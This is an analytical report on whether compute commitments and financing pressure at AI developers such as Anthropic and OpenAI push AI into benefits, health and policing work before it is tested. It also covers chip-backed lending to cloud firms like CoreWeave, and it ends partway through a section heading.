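# How financing pressure on AI developers shapes deployment into high-stakes public functions

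## What the claim says and what would count as evidence for it

The companies that train large artificial intelligence (AI) models have signed contracts for computing power worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and some still spend far more than they earn. In the same years, governments have started to use AI in benefits offices, hospitals, police forces and armies. Critics of the industry argue that financing pressure (the need to raise revenue or new capital by a certain date because of fixed obligations or investor expectations) pushes AI into public work where mistakes are serious, before anyone has shown that the systems can do that work.

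The claim has five links:

1. AI developers, the companies that train their own large models, carry large fixed obligations, mainly for compute: the specialised chips and data centres that train and run the models.
2. These obligations, together with what investors expect, make early revenue urgent.
3. The urgency turns vendors towards governments as customers. A vendor is any company that sells an AI system to a public body, whether or not it trained the model.
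4. Vendors use price, lobbying and contract terms to speed up adoption.
5. Public bodies then use the systems on real cases before anyone has shown that they work.

Every link has to hold, and each has to cause the next. If each link had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole chain would have about a one in three chance of being true.

Some of the claim's proponents argue for only part of the chain. In her *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Myers West (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that the industry's borrowing depends on the future revenue of a handful of developers, cited an estimate that AI needs $2 trillion in new revenue by 2030, and argued that a government bailout is already under way. This is an argument for the financial links, but it does not show that any agency used an untested system. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial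 Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, comes closer to the full claim by proposing that firms may speed up automation to justify past spending when investors expect more from AI than it delivers. He presents this as a conceptual proposition for others to test.

### How a developer earns and spends

AI developers sell access to their models, mostly through monthly subscriptions for individuals and usage fees for businesses. Usage is priced per token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has also shown advertisements since February 2026.

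The most detailed public accounts are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a company makes with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), about 80% of it from usage fees paid by businesses. Running the models for customers cost $2.4 billion, and compute for research and future models cost $9.7 billion.

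Serving customers used up about 15 cents of each dollar of the company's revenue, so nearly every extra sale helps pay for its other costs. Research cost four times as much and had to be paid for before the company knew what the next model would earn. A business with costs like these has reason to sell widely and early, and sometimes very cheaply, even without pressure from lenders.

Financing pressure differs from company to company, and the largest loss figures can mislead. Anthropic recorded a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). But Tully (2026) found in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that most of the $80 billion lost in the first half came from revaluing convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares), which used no cash. Without that and similar items, Anthropic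 had an operating profit of $1.62 billion for the half-year. It then had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, when it bought $5 billion of short-term compute, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

OpenAI is in a harder position. It spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion (Stan 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue reached $10 billion, but its operating loss was more than $10.9 billion, slightly larger than in the previous quarter (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). The two developers sell similar products to the same governments but differ widely in how badly they need the money, which makes comparing them a useful way to test the claim.

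### What makes a public function high-stakes

A high-stakes public function is a government task in which an error can deprive a person of income, liberty, health or life. Examples include deciding disability claims, ranking patients for treatment, matching a face to a suspect and choosing military targets. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives a slightly wider list of what such errors can affect, including employment and mobility. Government differs from most customers of AI because the people affected by its decisions cannot go elsewhere. A claimant who gets a wrong answer has no competing welfare office to try, and a fault in the system repeats in every similar case.

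Much government AI falls outside the definition of high-stakes. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* describes British civil service tools that transcribe meetings and sort responses to public consultations. Their errors waste time and may expose personal data, but they don't cause anyone to lose a pension. The stakes depend on how a tool is used. The same general chatbot is low-stakes when a caseworker drafts emails with it and high-stakes when she asks it whether an applicant qualifies. Counts of licences or contracts are therefore very weak evidence for the last step in the claim, that AI is being deployed in high-stakes functions.

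### Premature deployment

Deployment is premature if an agency uses a system on real cases before it can answer yes to all four of these questions:

1. Has someone tested the system on the actual task and on the population it will affect?
2. Does the agency know the error rate, and has it compared that rate with the error rate of the process the system replaces?
3. Can an affected person contest the result?
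4. Can the agency switch the system off and go back?

A high score on a medical exam does not answer the first question for a hospital triage desk, and good results on one state's claimants do not answer it for another's. The second question includes a comparison because officials also make mistakes. A system that gets 4% of claims wrong is an improvement on staff who get 7% wrong if their errors do similar damage, but wrongly refusing a claim and wrongly paying one are not equally harmful. On the third question, Privacy International points out that people cannot seek redress if they do not know that AI handled their case or at what stage. The fourth question concerns both contracts and staff. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* stresses the need for staff who can monitor a system after deployment and decide when to change or retire it. An agency that has dismissed the people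 who knew the old process may be unable to return to it.

Whether a deployment was premature depends on what the agency knew when it started. A system that passes on all four counts will still refuse some people wrongly, which is a harm and perhaps a reason to improve the system, but does not make the deployment premature. Deploying an untested system is premature even if the system happens to work well. A trial in which the software processes real files while staff decide without seeing its output counts as a test.

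An agency can also fail in the opposite way, by spending three years testing a tool that would have helped people from the first month. This failure gets less attention, and the people harmed by the delay rarely complain because they seldom know they lost anything.

### When it pays to skip the test

An agency can weigh these two failures against each other. Suppose it handles N cases a month and a proper test would take T months. The system may be useful, with a gain of b per case, or harmful, with a loss of h per case, and p is the chance that it is harmful. If it turns out to be harmful the agency must undo the deployment, reopening files and restoring the old process, at a one-off cost of L. Deploying without a prior test makes sense only if

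(1 − p)·b·N·T > p·(h·N·T + L)

The left side is the expected gain from starting T months early, and the right side is the expected loss. Everything after month T drops out because by then the agency knows the truth and acts on it, whether or not it started early.

Suppose a benefits agency handles 100,000 cases a month and would need six months to test a system before deploying it. A good system saves $5 a case. A harmful one costs $60 a case, mostly through wrongful refusals, plus $10 million to reverse. Over six months, the good system would save $3 million and the harmful one would cost $46 million. If the chance of harm is 10%, deploying without the test has an expected gain of $2.7 million and an expected loss of $4.6 million, so the agency should test first. Testing first is the better choice whenever the chance of harm is above about 6%.

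The same arithmetic can favour deploying without waiting for the test. If the chance of harm is only 2%, waiting costs the agency about $2 million on balance. If the gain were $30 a case, for example because the tool finds people who never claimed money they were entitled to, the agency could accept a chance of harm of up to 28%.

Live use often takes longer than a test to show whether a system is harmful, but the rule assumes they are equally fast. People whom the system wrongly refuses may not appeal, and without a comparison group nobody can tell whether the system or something else that year caused poor results. If the harm took 24 months to discover instead of six, the harmful system in the example would cost $154 million, and the break-even chance of harm would fall to about 2%.

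The rule also assumes that whoever decides counts all the losses, but the vendor and the agency may each count only some of them. A vendor that earned $1 a case and bore a tenth of the loss, through refunds or damage to its reputation, would gain from immediate deployment at any chance of harm up to about 13%, twice the agency's own limit. Any vendor has this conflict of interest, even one with no debts. Financing pressure makes it worse only if six months of early revenue are worth more to the vendor than their face value, for instance because it must show growth before a share sale. Officials can also undercount losses without any vendor's influence. An agency that counted only a tenth of the harm to claimants would accept a chance of harm of up to 18%.

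### What would confirm or refute each link

Contracts and company filings can mostly establish whether developers carry large fixed obligations. The relevant measure is how much a developer owes whether or not it uses the computing capacity, relative to its revenue. This part of the claim would fail if developers could cancel cheaply or resell the capacity they had reserved. It initially looks strong for Anthropic, which reported compute commitments of $895.4 billion in its amended filing.

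Urgency is harder to establish, because a company can owe a great deal and still have time. Good evidence would be internal documents that tie a launch or a sales target to a financing date, or a pattern in which the developers shortest of cash release soonest. Anthropic states in its S-1, as Kahn reports, that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. But it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, by Tully's account, and then raised another $81.34 billion in its November 2026 share sale. Investors also have less control over Anthropic because it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests with those of others, and because a trust with no financial stake in the company can elect most of its directors.

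There is also some testimony from inside the industry. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers about whether companies would release models able to speed up AI research itself. Financial pressure was the most common reason for expecting release, raised in 10 interviews. But of the 20 people who gave a clear view, only a fifth expected release, while half expected companies to keep such models to themselves. Limited compute, one of the main reasons for keeping them, also came up in 10 interviews. These are opinions about future models, and only a minority of the 182 researchers invited agreed to take part. The interviews do suggest that financial considerations can also discourage release, since a developer short of compute has a reason to turn away customers who pay little.

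If financing pressure is pushing AI developers towards government work, their sales efforts should grow when finances tighten, and public contracts, or the standing they confer, should matter to investors. A sales team in Washington is not enough to show this. Fortune (2024) made the connection early, reporting that AI companies that had treated defence work as taboo were revising their policies as their costs rose. That timing fits the claim, but a change in political mood or in the models' usefulness would explain it about as well.

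Whether price, lobbying and contract terms speed up adoption depends on what agencies would have done otherwise. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their models to US federal agencies for $1, which Privacy International argues will entrench the two companies and shut out smaller rivals. Evidence that agencies adopted the discounted tools sooner or more widely than comparable full-price tools would support the claim that such offers speed up adoption, while evidence that agencies adopted their own systems just as fast would weaken it. The British government built several of its tools in-house, although at least one of them runs on an OpenAI model.

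Testing the last link, use before proof, requires checking agency records case by case against the four questions. Critics sometimes infer it from the contracts alone. Tech Policy Press, for example, argued that the harms of large-scale deployment outweigh what the federal government hopes to gain from the $1 deals. That may be right, but a deal that gives staff access to a chatbot does not show that anyone used it to decide a claim. The link would fail if agencies had tested the systems that do decide claims.

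### Why heavy debt and fast adoption prove little together

If developers borrowed heavily and agencies adopted AI quickly in the same two years, that would fit the claim, but it would also fit several other explanations. Better models would by themselves make lenders more willing to lend and agencies more willing to buy. Causation could also run the other way, if the prospect of government customers persuades investors to fund developers. Governments also have their own reasons to move quickly. Britain's AI plan calls for the public sector to "pilot and scale" AI services, the European Union set out to mobilise €200 billion of AI investment, and Privacy International, a critic of the vendors, describes governments competing to be first.

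The federal discount deals show why it is hard to detect financing pressure from a company's offers. Built In's *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government* infers that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, needed a government endorsement because of its debts, while Google and Anthropic, whose AI earnings were rising, wanted the prestige. If companies in such different financial health make much the same offer, we cannot tell from the offer which of them is under pressure.

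Comparisons would be stronger evidence. One could follow a single vendor before and after it raises money. If the need for cash drives Anthropic's government sales, the sales effort should ease after a share sale of $81 billion, unless new compute commitments renew that need. Another could compare vendors that sell to the same agency, to see whether those with weaker finances push harder for early use or resist testing clauses. A third could examine systems that agencies built themselves, or bought from vendors without impatient investors, to see how often governments rush deployment when no vendor is under financing pressure.

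## Fixed computing bills and revenue that can be withdrawn

An AI developer that loses a tenth of its customers still has to pay for the chips it reserved years earlier, whereas a bakery that loses a tenth of its customers can buy less flour. Whether the first two links of the chain hold depends on how much this hurts the developer and how soon.

AI is a capital-intensive business, meaning that it needs a lot of buildings and equipment for each dollar of sales, although the developers' own accounts barely show this. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, points out that the assets sit on other companies' balance sheets. Those companies buy the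 chips and buildings and recover the cost from Anthropic's payments, so Anthropic pays for the capital through a fixed bill.

### How fixed costs magnify a fall in sales

Operating leverage is the extent to which a change in sales produces a larger change in profit because some costs stay the same. Take a hypothetical developer with revenue of $60 billion, fixed costs of $50 billion (mostly compute) and variable costs of 10% of revenue. In billions of dollars, its profit is

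profit = 0.9 × revenue − 50

which gives a surplus of $4 billion. If revenue falls by 10%, to $54 billion, the developer keeps $48.6 billion after variable costs and makes a loss of $1.4 billion. It only takes a 7.4% fall in revenue to wipe out the surplus. A consulting firm with the same revenue and the same $4 billion profit, but with fixed costs of $5 billion and variable costs of 85% of revenue, would still earn $3.1 billion after the same 10% fall.

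Leverage also magnifies gains. If the developer's revenue rises by 10%, its profit more than doubles, to $9.4 billion, and this potential is a large part of what attracts investors. A price cut does more damage than an equal loss of customers because it does not reduce the cost of serving customers. If prices fall by 10% and usage stays the same, that cost stays at $6 billion and the developer loses $2 billion.

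Even so, a developer with idle chips could charge a new customer, such as a government agency, a quarter of the usual price and still be better off, but a developer whose chips are all busy would earn more by selling the capacity to someone else.

Anthropic has mostly benefited from fixed computing bills, because its sales grew faster than the capacity it had reserved in advance. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that its compute bill was about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of revenue a year later. All compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). The $9.7 billion that Kahn gave for research compute is larger than that total, so it probably includes salaries and other research costs.

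The trend reversed in the third quarter. Revenue rose 47% but compute costs rose 77%, which brought compute costs to 58 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter, according to calculations in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The main cause was the short-term compute that led to that quarter's operating loss, because it costs much more than compute under Anthropic's long contracts.

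### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's first filing, in October 2026, left the total of its commitments blank, so reporters added up the contracts and got different totals. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion with chip leases. Tully counted $630 billion across seven contracts. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a range of $542 billion to $567 billion, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives roughly $800 billion.

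Most of the gap seems to come from what each count includes. Two items account almost exactly for the difference between Kahn's lower and upper figures. One is $125.2 billion in rent for Anthropic Direct, under which Anthropic leases chips in data centres that its partners set up and manage. The other is the $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for capacity on Google's chips, to be delivered between 2028 and 2031. The second sum is an estimate that depends on delivery and pricing, and Anthropic leaves it out of its table of commitments.

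Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November put its total commitments at $895.4 billion, including leases that have not started and deals signed after September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that about $447.5 billion of this falls in the period to the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. About $213.8 billion is for arrangements that can still be ended or that begin only if certain conditions are met, which leaves about $682 billion in firmer commitments. The total excludes compute deals with no fixed price, which could add another $150 billion to $175 billion.

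The $69.8 billion due in the twelve months to September 2027 is the most useful figure for judging urgency. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is equivalent to $68 billion a year, so at its current rate of sales the company would spend all its revenue on these contracts before paying any staff.

The largest supply contracts differ a great deal in how easily Anthropic can leave them:

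| Supplier | Commitment | Runs to | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | May 2033 | After a serious breach by Microsoft, or for capacity it never delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |

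The first three are take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer pays for the agreed capacity even if it doesn't use it. Rijo noticed that Google's figure rose from $114.5 billion in the week between the two filings. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also rents out AI chips, and its deal with Anthropic has grown quickly too. In May, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the payments at $1.25 billion a month, and Zinner expects them to reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything.

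### How a commitment differs from a debt

These sums are commitments to buy computing capacity that suppliers have not yet delivered, though news coverage often treats them as money Anthropic has borrowed. Anthropic pays only as the capacity arrives, as Sean (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. A borrower has already received the money and must repay it with interest on fixed dates, whatever happens to the thing it bought.

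A developer's computing bill can shrink if a supplier fails to deliver the capacity. A $34.9 billion part of Anthropic's deal with Lambda, a cloud company, ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its building. Anthropic warns investors about this as a risk because it needs the chips.

At the end of March 2026, OpenAI had no debt but had about $665 billion of purchase commitments that did not appear on its balance sheet. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports these figures from The Information's review of the company's financial statements.

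Once the chips are running, a take-or-pay computing contract is about as burdensome as a loan, because the developer owes the money even if the chips sit idle. The two still differ if the developer cannot pay. A lender can usually demand the whole sum at once and seize any collateral. A supplier is more likely to claim the shortfall or renegotiate, and Anthropic's suppliers have unusually strong reasons to renegotiate. Google, Amazon and Microsoft own shares in Anthropic and would damage their own investment by pushing it into insolvency. SpaceX could lose a major source of revenue, since it earned 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, about $5 billion, from a single customer that Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic.

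AI developers' computing commitments also create debt for data-centre companies, which borrow against their tenants' promises to pay. Their lenders are less patient than a supplier that owns shares in its customer.

### Customers who can leave

Anthropic's customers have promised to pay it far less than it has promised to pay its suppliers. In the first nine months of 2026, usage fees brought in $26.3 billion and subscriptions $6.9 billion. Kahn found that much of the revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of signed business still to deliver, less than two months of sales at the third-quarter rate.

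Anthropic has tried to narrow the gap between fixed computing bills and revenue that can be withdrawn by offering lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. A public body willing to sign for several years is therefore worth more to a developer than its current usage suggests.

Revenue can also fall without customers leaving. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced sales growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its nine-month revenue, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who had broken its usage policy. Strictly enforcing that policy would therefore reduce revenue. In the hypothetical example above, losing 7% of revenue would use up nearly the whole surplus.

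Anthropic's agreement with Google is the most direct evidence that its funding depends on its sales. Google has promised up to $20 billion of further financing through December 2030, but some of it depends on Anthropic meeting revenue targets over the preceding twelve months, and Google can defer payment if Anthropic misses them. This financing pressure has probably not caused much strain so far. Anthropic says that it has historically beaten the targets, and it had drawn none of the money by the end of June. Amazon's promise of up to $15 billion depends on milestones for compute capacity instead.

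So far, customers have chosen to buy more. Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers spend now with what they spent a year earlier, was about 900% in September, meaning they were spending about nine times as much. That growth is weak evidence of what the same customers would do in a recession or if a rival released a much better model.

### The case against urgency

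By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion when it filed, so it had spent only about $10 billion more than it had earned since its founding. Tully counted $122 billion in cash and short-term investments alone. Anthropic's operations generated $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of 2026.

The $81 billion share sale in November was a record, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors paid $83 a share, according to Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026), which was above the range of $70 to $78 that Anthropic gave the day before pricing in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Under that last plan, existing shareholders were selling about 3% of the shares on offer, so Anthropic itself probably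 received about $79 billion. With the earlier cash, that makes roughly $210 billion.

Whether Anthropic makes an operating profit depends on the measure. Its first-half profit of $1.62 billion is an adjusted figure that excludes share-based pay, among other items. Adjusted profit was $2.46 billion in the third quarter alone, although the margin fell to 15% from 19% in the second quarter. On the standard measure, Anthropic made an operating loss in both periods, including $693 million in the first half despite a profitable second quarter. Neither loss is large for a company with $33 billion of revenue in nine months, and the third-quarter loss came partly from buying extra compute during heavy demand.

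Exit clauses offer some protection. If Anthropic gave SpaceX notice at the earliest date allowed, it could leave both agreements by the end of May 2027 and save up to $37 billion a year. But SpaceX can leave on the same terms, so Anthropic could also lose the capacity when it needs it. The other conditions and exit rights matter mostly in later years. Of the $213.8 billion that is conditional or terminable, Anthropic expects to pay only about $4.3 billion before October 2027, so cancelling would hardly change next year's bill.

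Anthropic could also sublet capacity it does not need, if its contracts allow that. SpaceX already earns billions by renting out its chips. Short-term compute cost much more than long-term compute in late 2026, so a developer with spare long-term capacity could have sublet it at a profit. But subletting is least profitable when developers need the income. A slump that left Anthropic's data centres idle would probably do the same to its rivals', and the price of spare chips would collapse as they all tried to rent them out.

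In the third quarter, Anthropic's costs other than compute were about $5.7 billion, excluding a one-off $2 billion for matching employees' donations. At that rate they would come to $23 billion over a year. Together with the $69.8 billion of commitments, Anthropic would need roughly $92 billion of revenue in the year to September 2027 to cover its costs. Cape Fear Advisors projects $82 billion if growth slows and $194 billion if the third quarter's pace continues. Slower growth would leave a gap of about $11 billion, which Anthropic could cover from its cash many times over.

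If revenue instead stopped growing, the gap would be about $25 billion in the first year. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the commitments average about $116 billion a year, and the gap would widen to about $71 billion a year. Anthropic's $210 billion would last until the spring of 2030, or until the summer of 2029 if revenue fell by 30% and stayed there.

These dates are approximate. They assume that every conditional deal goes ahead, which pushes them earlier, and they leave out compute deals with no fixed price, which pushes them later. Still, it is hard to get a date before 2028 from the published figures without assuming a near-collapse in sales. Anthropic's statement that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments is true of the bills that arrive from late 2027 onwards, but it does not mean that the company needs any particular contract this year to stay solvent.

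### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has much less financial room. It spent $34 billion in 2025, including about $19 billion on research and development and nearly $6 billion on sales and marketing, according to Stan. Sales and marketing spending equaled about 45 cents for every dollar of revenue. Revenue beat the company's own target by $3 billion, but costs grew faster.

OpenAI's commitments are also larger relative to its sales. The $665 billion reported for March is nearly 17 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, while Anthropic's $895.4 billion is about 13 times its own. The comparison is imperfect because the dates differ and OpenAI's figure, unlike Anthropic's, is not broken down into firm and conditional parts.

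Earlier in 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors. If its operating losses stayed at the third-quarter level of about $11 billion and used an equal amount of cash, that money would run out in early 2029. Some of the loss is probably share-based pay, which uses no cash, so the money would last longer. If its compute bill rose as steeply as Anthropic's, the money would run out sooner, perhaps by a year or more. In June 2026 the company was preparing a confidential filing for a share sale, which the regulator reviews in draft before the public sees it. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI cannot currently cover its operating costs from sales, so it depends on investors continuing to believe in its growth.

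Google can pay for AI with profits from its other businesses, such as advertising. If the hypothetical developer above belonged to a group whose other businesses made $120 billion a year in profit, the 10% fall in AI revenue that pushed the developer into loss would reduce the group's profit from $124 billion to $118.6 billion, or about 4%. The group would not have to raise new money by a certain date. Google also gains from other developers' spending commitments, including $121.3 billion that Anthropic has promised to pay it.

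It is harder to tell whether Google's AI pays for itself. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) notes that conglomerates such as Google and Meta do not disclose the revenues and profits of their AI research units. Google's shareholders may also demand returns on its spending, and a company with no debt can still rush a product to keep up with a competitor.

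On these figures, OpenAI is under financing pressure now, Anthropic would come under it from about 2028 if its growth stalled, and Google faces little pressure from compute bills. If those bills are why AI enters public services too early, we would expect OpenAI to push hardest for quick deployment and Google least.

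## Loans secured on chips that lose value quickly

Cloud companies that rent chips to AI developers usually borrow most of the money to buy them. CoreWeave, whose customers include Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, is the best-documented example. It had $46.9 billion of debt after the third quarter of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). Many of its lenders hold the chips as collateral, which they may seize and sell if CoreWeave stops paying.

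AI chips lose value much faster than buildings or aircraft. That loss matters to the claim that financing pressure shapes deployment only if some of the cost reaches the developer and makes it need revenue more urgently.

### How the loan works

Most chip-backed loans follow the same steps:

1. A customer signs a take-or-pay contract to rent chips for several years, and often pays part of the price in advance.
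2. The cloud company sets up a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to borrow money and hold assets, and transfers the contract to it.
3. Lenders advance the vehicle most of the cost of the chips, releasing the money as the chips arrive.
4. The customer's payments go to the vehicle, which pays the lenders first and passes whatever is left to the cloud company.
5. If the payments stop, the lenders can seize the chips and sell them or rent them to someone else.

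Two investment firms, Magnetar and Blackstone, led the first large loan of this kind, $2.3 billion to CoreWeave in August 2023. Lenders had accepted computer hardware as security before, but Data Gravity's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), a newsletter from a venture capital firm, describes this loan as the first to combine AI chips and customer contracts in one vehicle on such a scale. The lenders sized the loan so that contract payments would repay them in full before the chips became obsolete.

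The vehicle also protects lenders from the cloud company's other problems. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave*, read the filed agreements and found that under four of the loans, a serious breach of the customer contract stops cash from passing up to CoreWeave. Under the March 2026 loan, CoreWeave's bankruptcy would have the same effect.

Lenders decide how much to lend mainly by comparing the cash the contract brings in after running costs with the loan payments, which they can do without knowing the resale price of the chips. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) report in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* that when the chip maker Nvidia guarantees the rent, banks want that cash to be at least 1.3 times the interest and repayments, which typically allows a loan of 70% to 80% of the hardware's value. A $700 million loan repaid over four years at 6% interest would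 require $217 million in payments in the first year, so the contract would have to bring in about $282 million after running costs.

### Why the customer matters more than the chips

The table shows the interest on six CoreWeave loans, in percentage points above the benchmark rate for overnight borrowing.

| Date | Amount | Customer behind the loan | Points above benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | $2.3 billion | Investment-grade | 6.0 to 8.7 (estimate) |
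| Mid-2025 | $2.6 billion | OpenAI | 4.00 |
| March 2026 | $8.5 billion | Meta, by press reports | 2.25 |
| May 2026 | $3.1 billion | Two customers below investment grade | 4.50 |
| August 2026 | $2.6 billion | Contracts of about three years | 5.50 |
| December 2026 | $4.3 billion | Meta | 3.25 |

Data Gravity estimated the 2023 figure from a reported total cost of 11% to 14% and also supplied the August 2026 figure. The OpenAI rate comes from Chowdhry's *CoreWeave* (2025), and the December rate comes from 金融界's *CoreWeave以Meta GPU租约抵押寻求43亿美元贷款 收益率7.6%* (2026).

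The loans of March and May 2026 make the best comparison because CoreWeave borrowed against broadly the same hardware both times. In March it paid 2.25 points above the benchmark, or about 5.9% at a fixed rate. The rating agency Moody's rated that loan A3, comfortably within investment grade, the band for borrowers unlikely to default. The loan that CoreWeave (2026) announced in May had twice the margin, and Moody's rated it Ba2, five steps lower and below investment grade, although CoreWeave itself guaranteed the May loan and not the March one.

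Market conditions also move these rates. The Next Web's *CoreWeave’s borrowing costs just fell from 10% to 7%* describes bonds for a CoreWeave data centre in North Dakota that paid 7%, down from 10% for the same project six months earlier. But falling rates make later loans cheaper, so they cannot explain why the May loan cost more than the March one. Other borrowers fit the pattern. Nebius and Lambda, two smaller cloud companies, paid 2.5 and 3 points above the benchmark in the summer of 2026. Lambda stressed its investment-grade customer in its announcement. According to Data Gravity, small companies without such a customer still get quotes of 8 to 9 points.

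CoreWeave's own credit counts for little in these loans, as its other debt shows. In June 2026 it sold ordinary notes, with no chips behind them, at 9.625%, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on €2 Billion Euro Notes and $1.25 Billion Notes* (2026). By mid-October investors were demanding about 15%, as EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026) reported. Yet investors accepted about 7.6% on the chip-backed December loan, while the ordinary notes yielded about 16%. They placed orders of more than $8 billion for the loan, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026).

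CoreWeave's troubles raised its borrowing costs. In March, its fixed rate was about 0.9 percentage points above the rate on Meta's five-year bonds. The rate on its December loan is about 1.75 points above the rate on the notes Meta sold in November, so the premium for the risk that CoreWeave fails to deliver has roughly doubled. Its ordinary borrowing costs rose by about six points over the second half of the year.

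The customer also affects how much lenders will lend. One earlier loan covers 90% of the value of one class of contract, reportedly with Microsoft, and 75% of another, reportedly with OpenAI. *AI Credit*, a guide to these deals from the rating agency KBRA, likewise ties credit quality more to how durable the cash flow is than to the hardware.

The August 2026 loan runs for about five years, but the contracts behind it run for about three (Global Data Center Hub, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*, 2026). CoreWeave's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, presented the shorter contracts as a sign of lenders' confidence (*Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility*, 2026), but the lenders charged the highest margin of the year. For the last two years of the loan, the lenders depend on someone renting the chips again, so they have a reason to care how fast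 the chips age.

### The dispute over useful life

Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect it to earn money. CoreWeave uses six years and Nebius uses four for the same hardware. On $1 billion of chips, the annual charge is $167 million over six years and $250 million over four. Sceptics such as the investors Jim Chanos and Michael Burry put the true economic life at two to three years, which would raise the charge to about $400 million. The choice changes reported profit but not cash, so a company with a long schedule can look healthier than it is for several years.

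Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a chip to age. KBRA's *AI Compute Financings* notes that a chip may run for many years even as newer ones do more work for the same electricity. An outdated chip is worth running as long as it rents for more than its power, space and repairs cost.

Rents give some support to each side. Nvidia's H100, a mainstay of the early loans, rented for about $8 an hour in early 2024, $1.70 in October 2025 and about $2.35 in March 2026. In mid-October 2026, transactions averaged $2.74 an hour, while advertised rates were $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Rents fell by about 60% a year up to the October 2025 low, and by about a third a year over the whole period.

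CoreWeave's managers said its older chips cost customers 30% to 50% more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Prices should not rise like that for equipment with a life of two to three years, so the 2026 evidence favours the longer depreciation schedules. But the increase came from a shortage of chips, and the loans are most at risk in a glut.

Sales of used chips would be better evidence of how quickly chips lose value, but public data on them is limited. According to Data Gravity, the broadest public dataset covers 10,911 units sold over three years for $26.3 million. That is about $2,400 each, so most were probably old or cheap models. By comparison, Manheim, the used-car auction company whose prices car lenders rely on, handles more than 5 million sales a year.

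Existing estimates of resale value depend on how the owner sells. A cluster of two- to three-year-old chips may fetch 50% to 70% of its original price if the buyer takes it over while it is running, and perhaps 30% to 50% in a distressed sale, where the machines have to be removed and recertified. If both ranges describe chips about two and a half years old, the annual loss in value is 13% to 24% for a running cluster and 24% to 38% in a distressed sale.

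Data Gravity searched the newest CoreWeave loan agreement for the terms lenders use to check hardware values against an outside price, such as "appraisal", "residual value" and "loan-to-value", and found none. The agreement does define a depreciated amount for the chips, so the lenders appear to rely on a fixed depreciation schedule.

### When the chips no longer cover the loan

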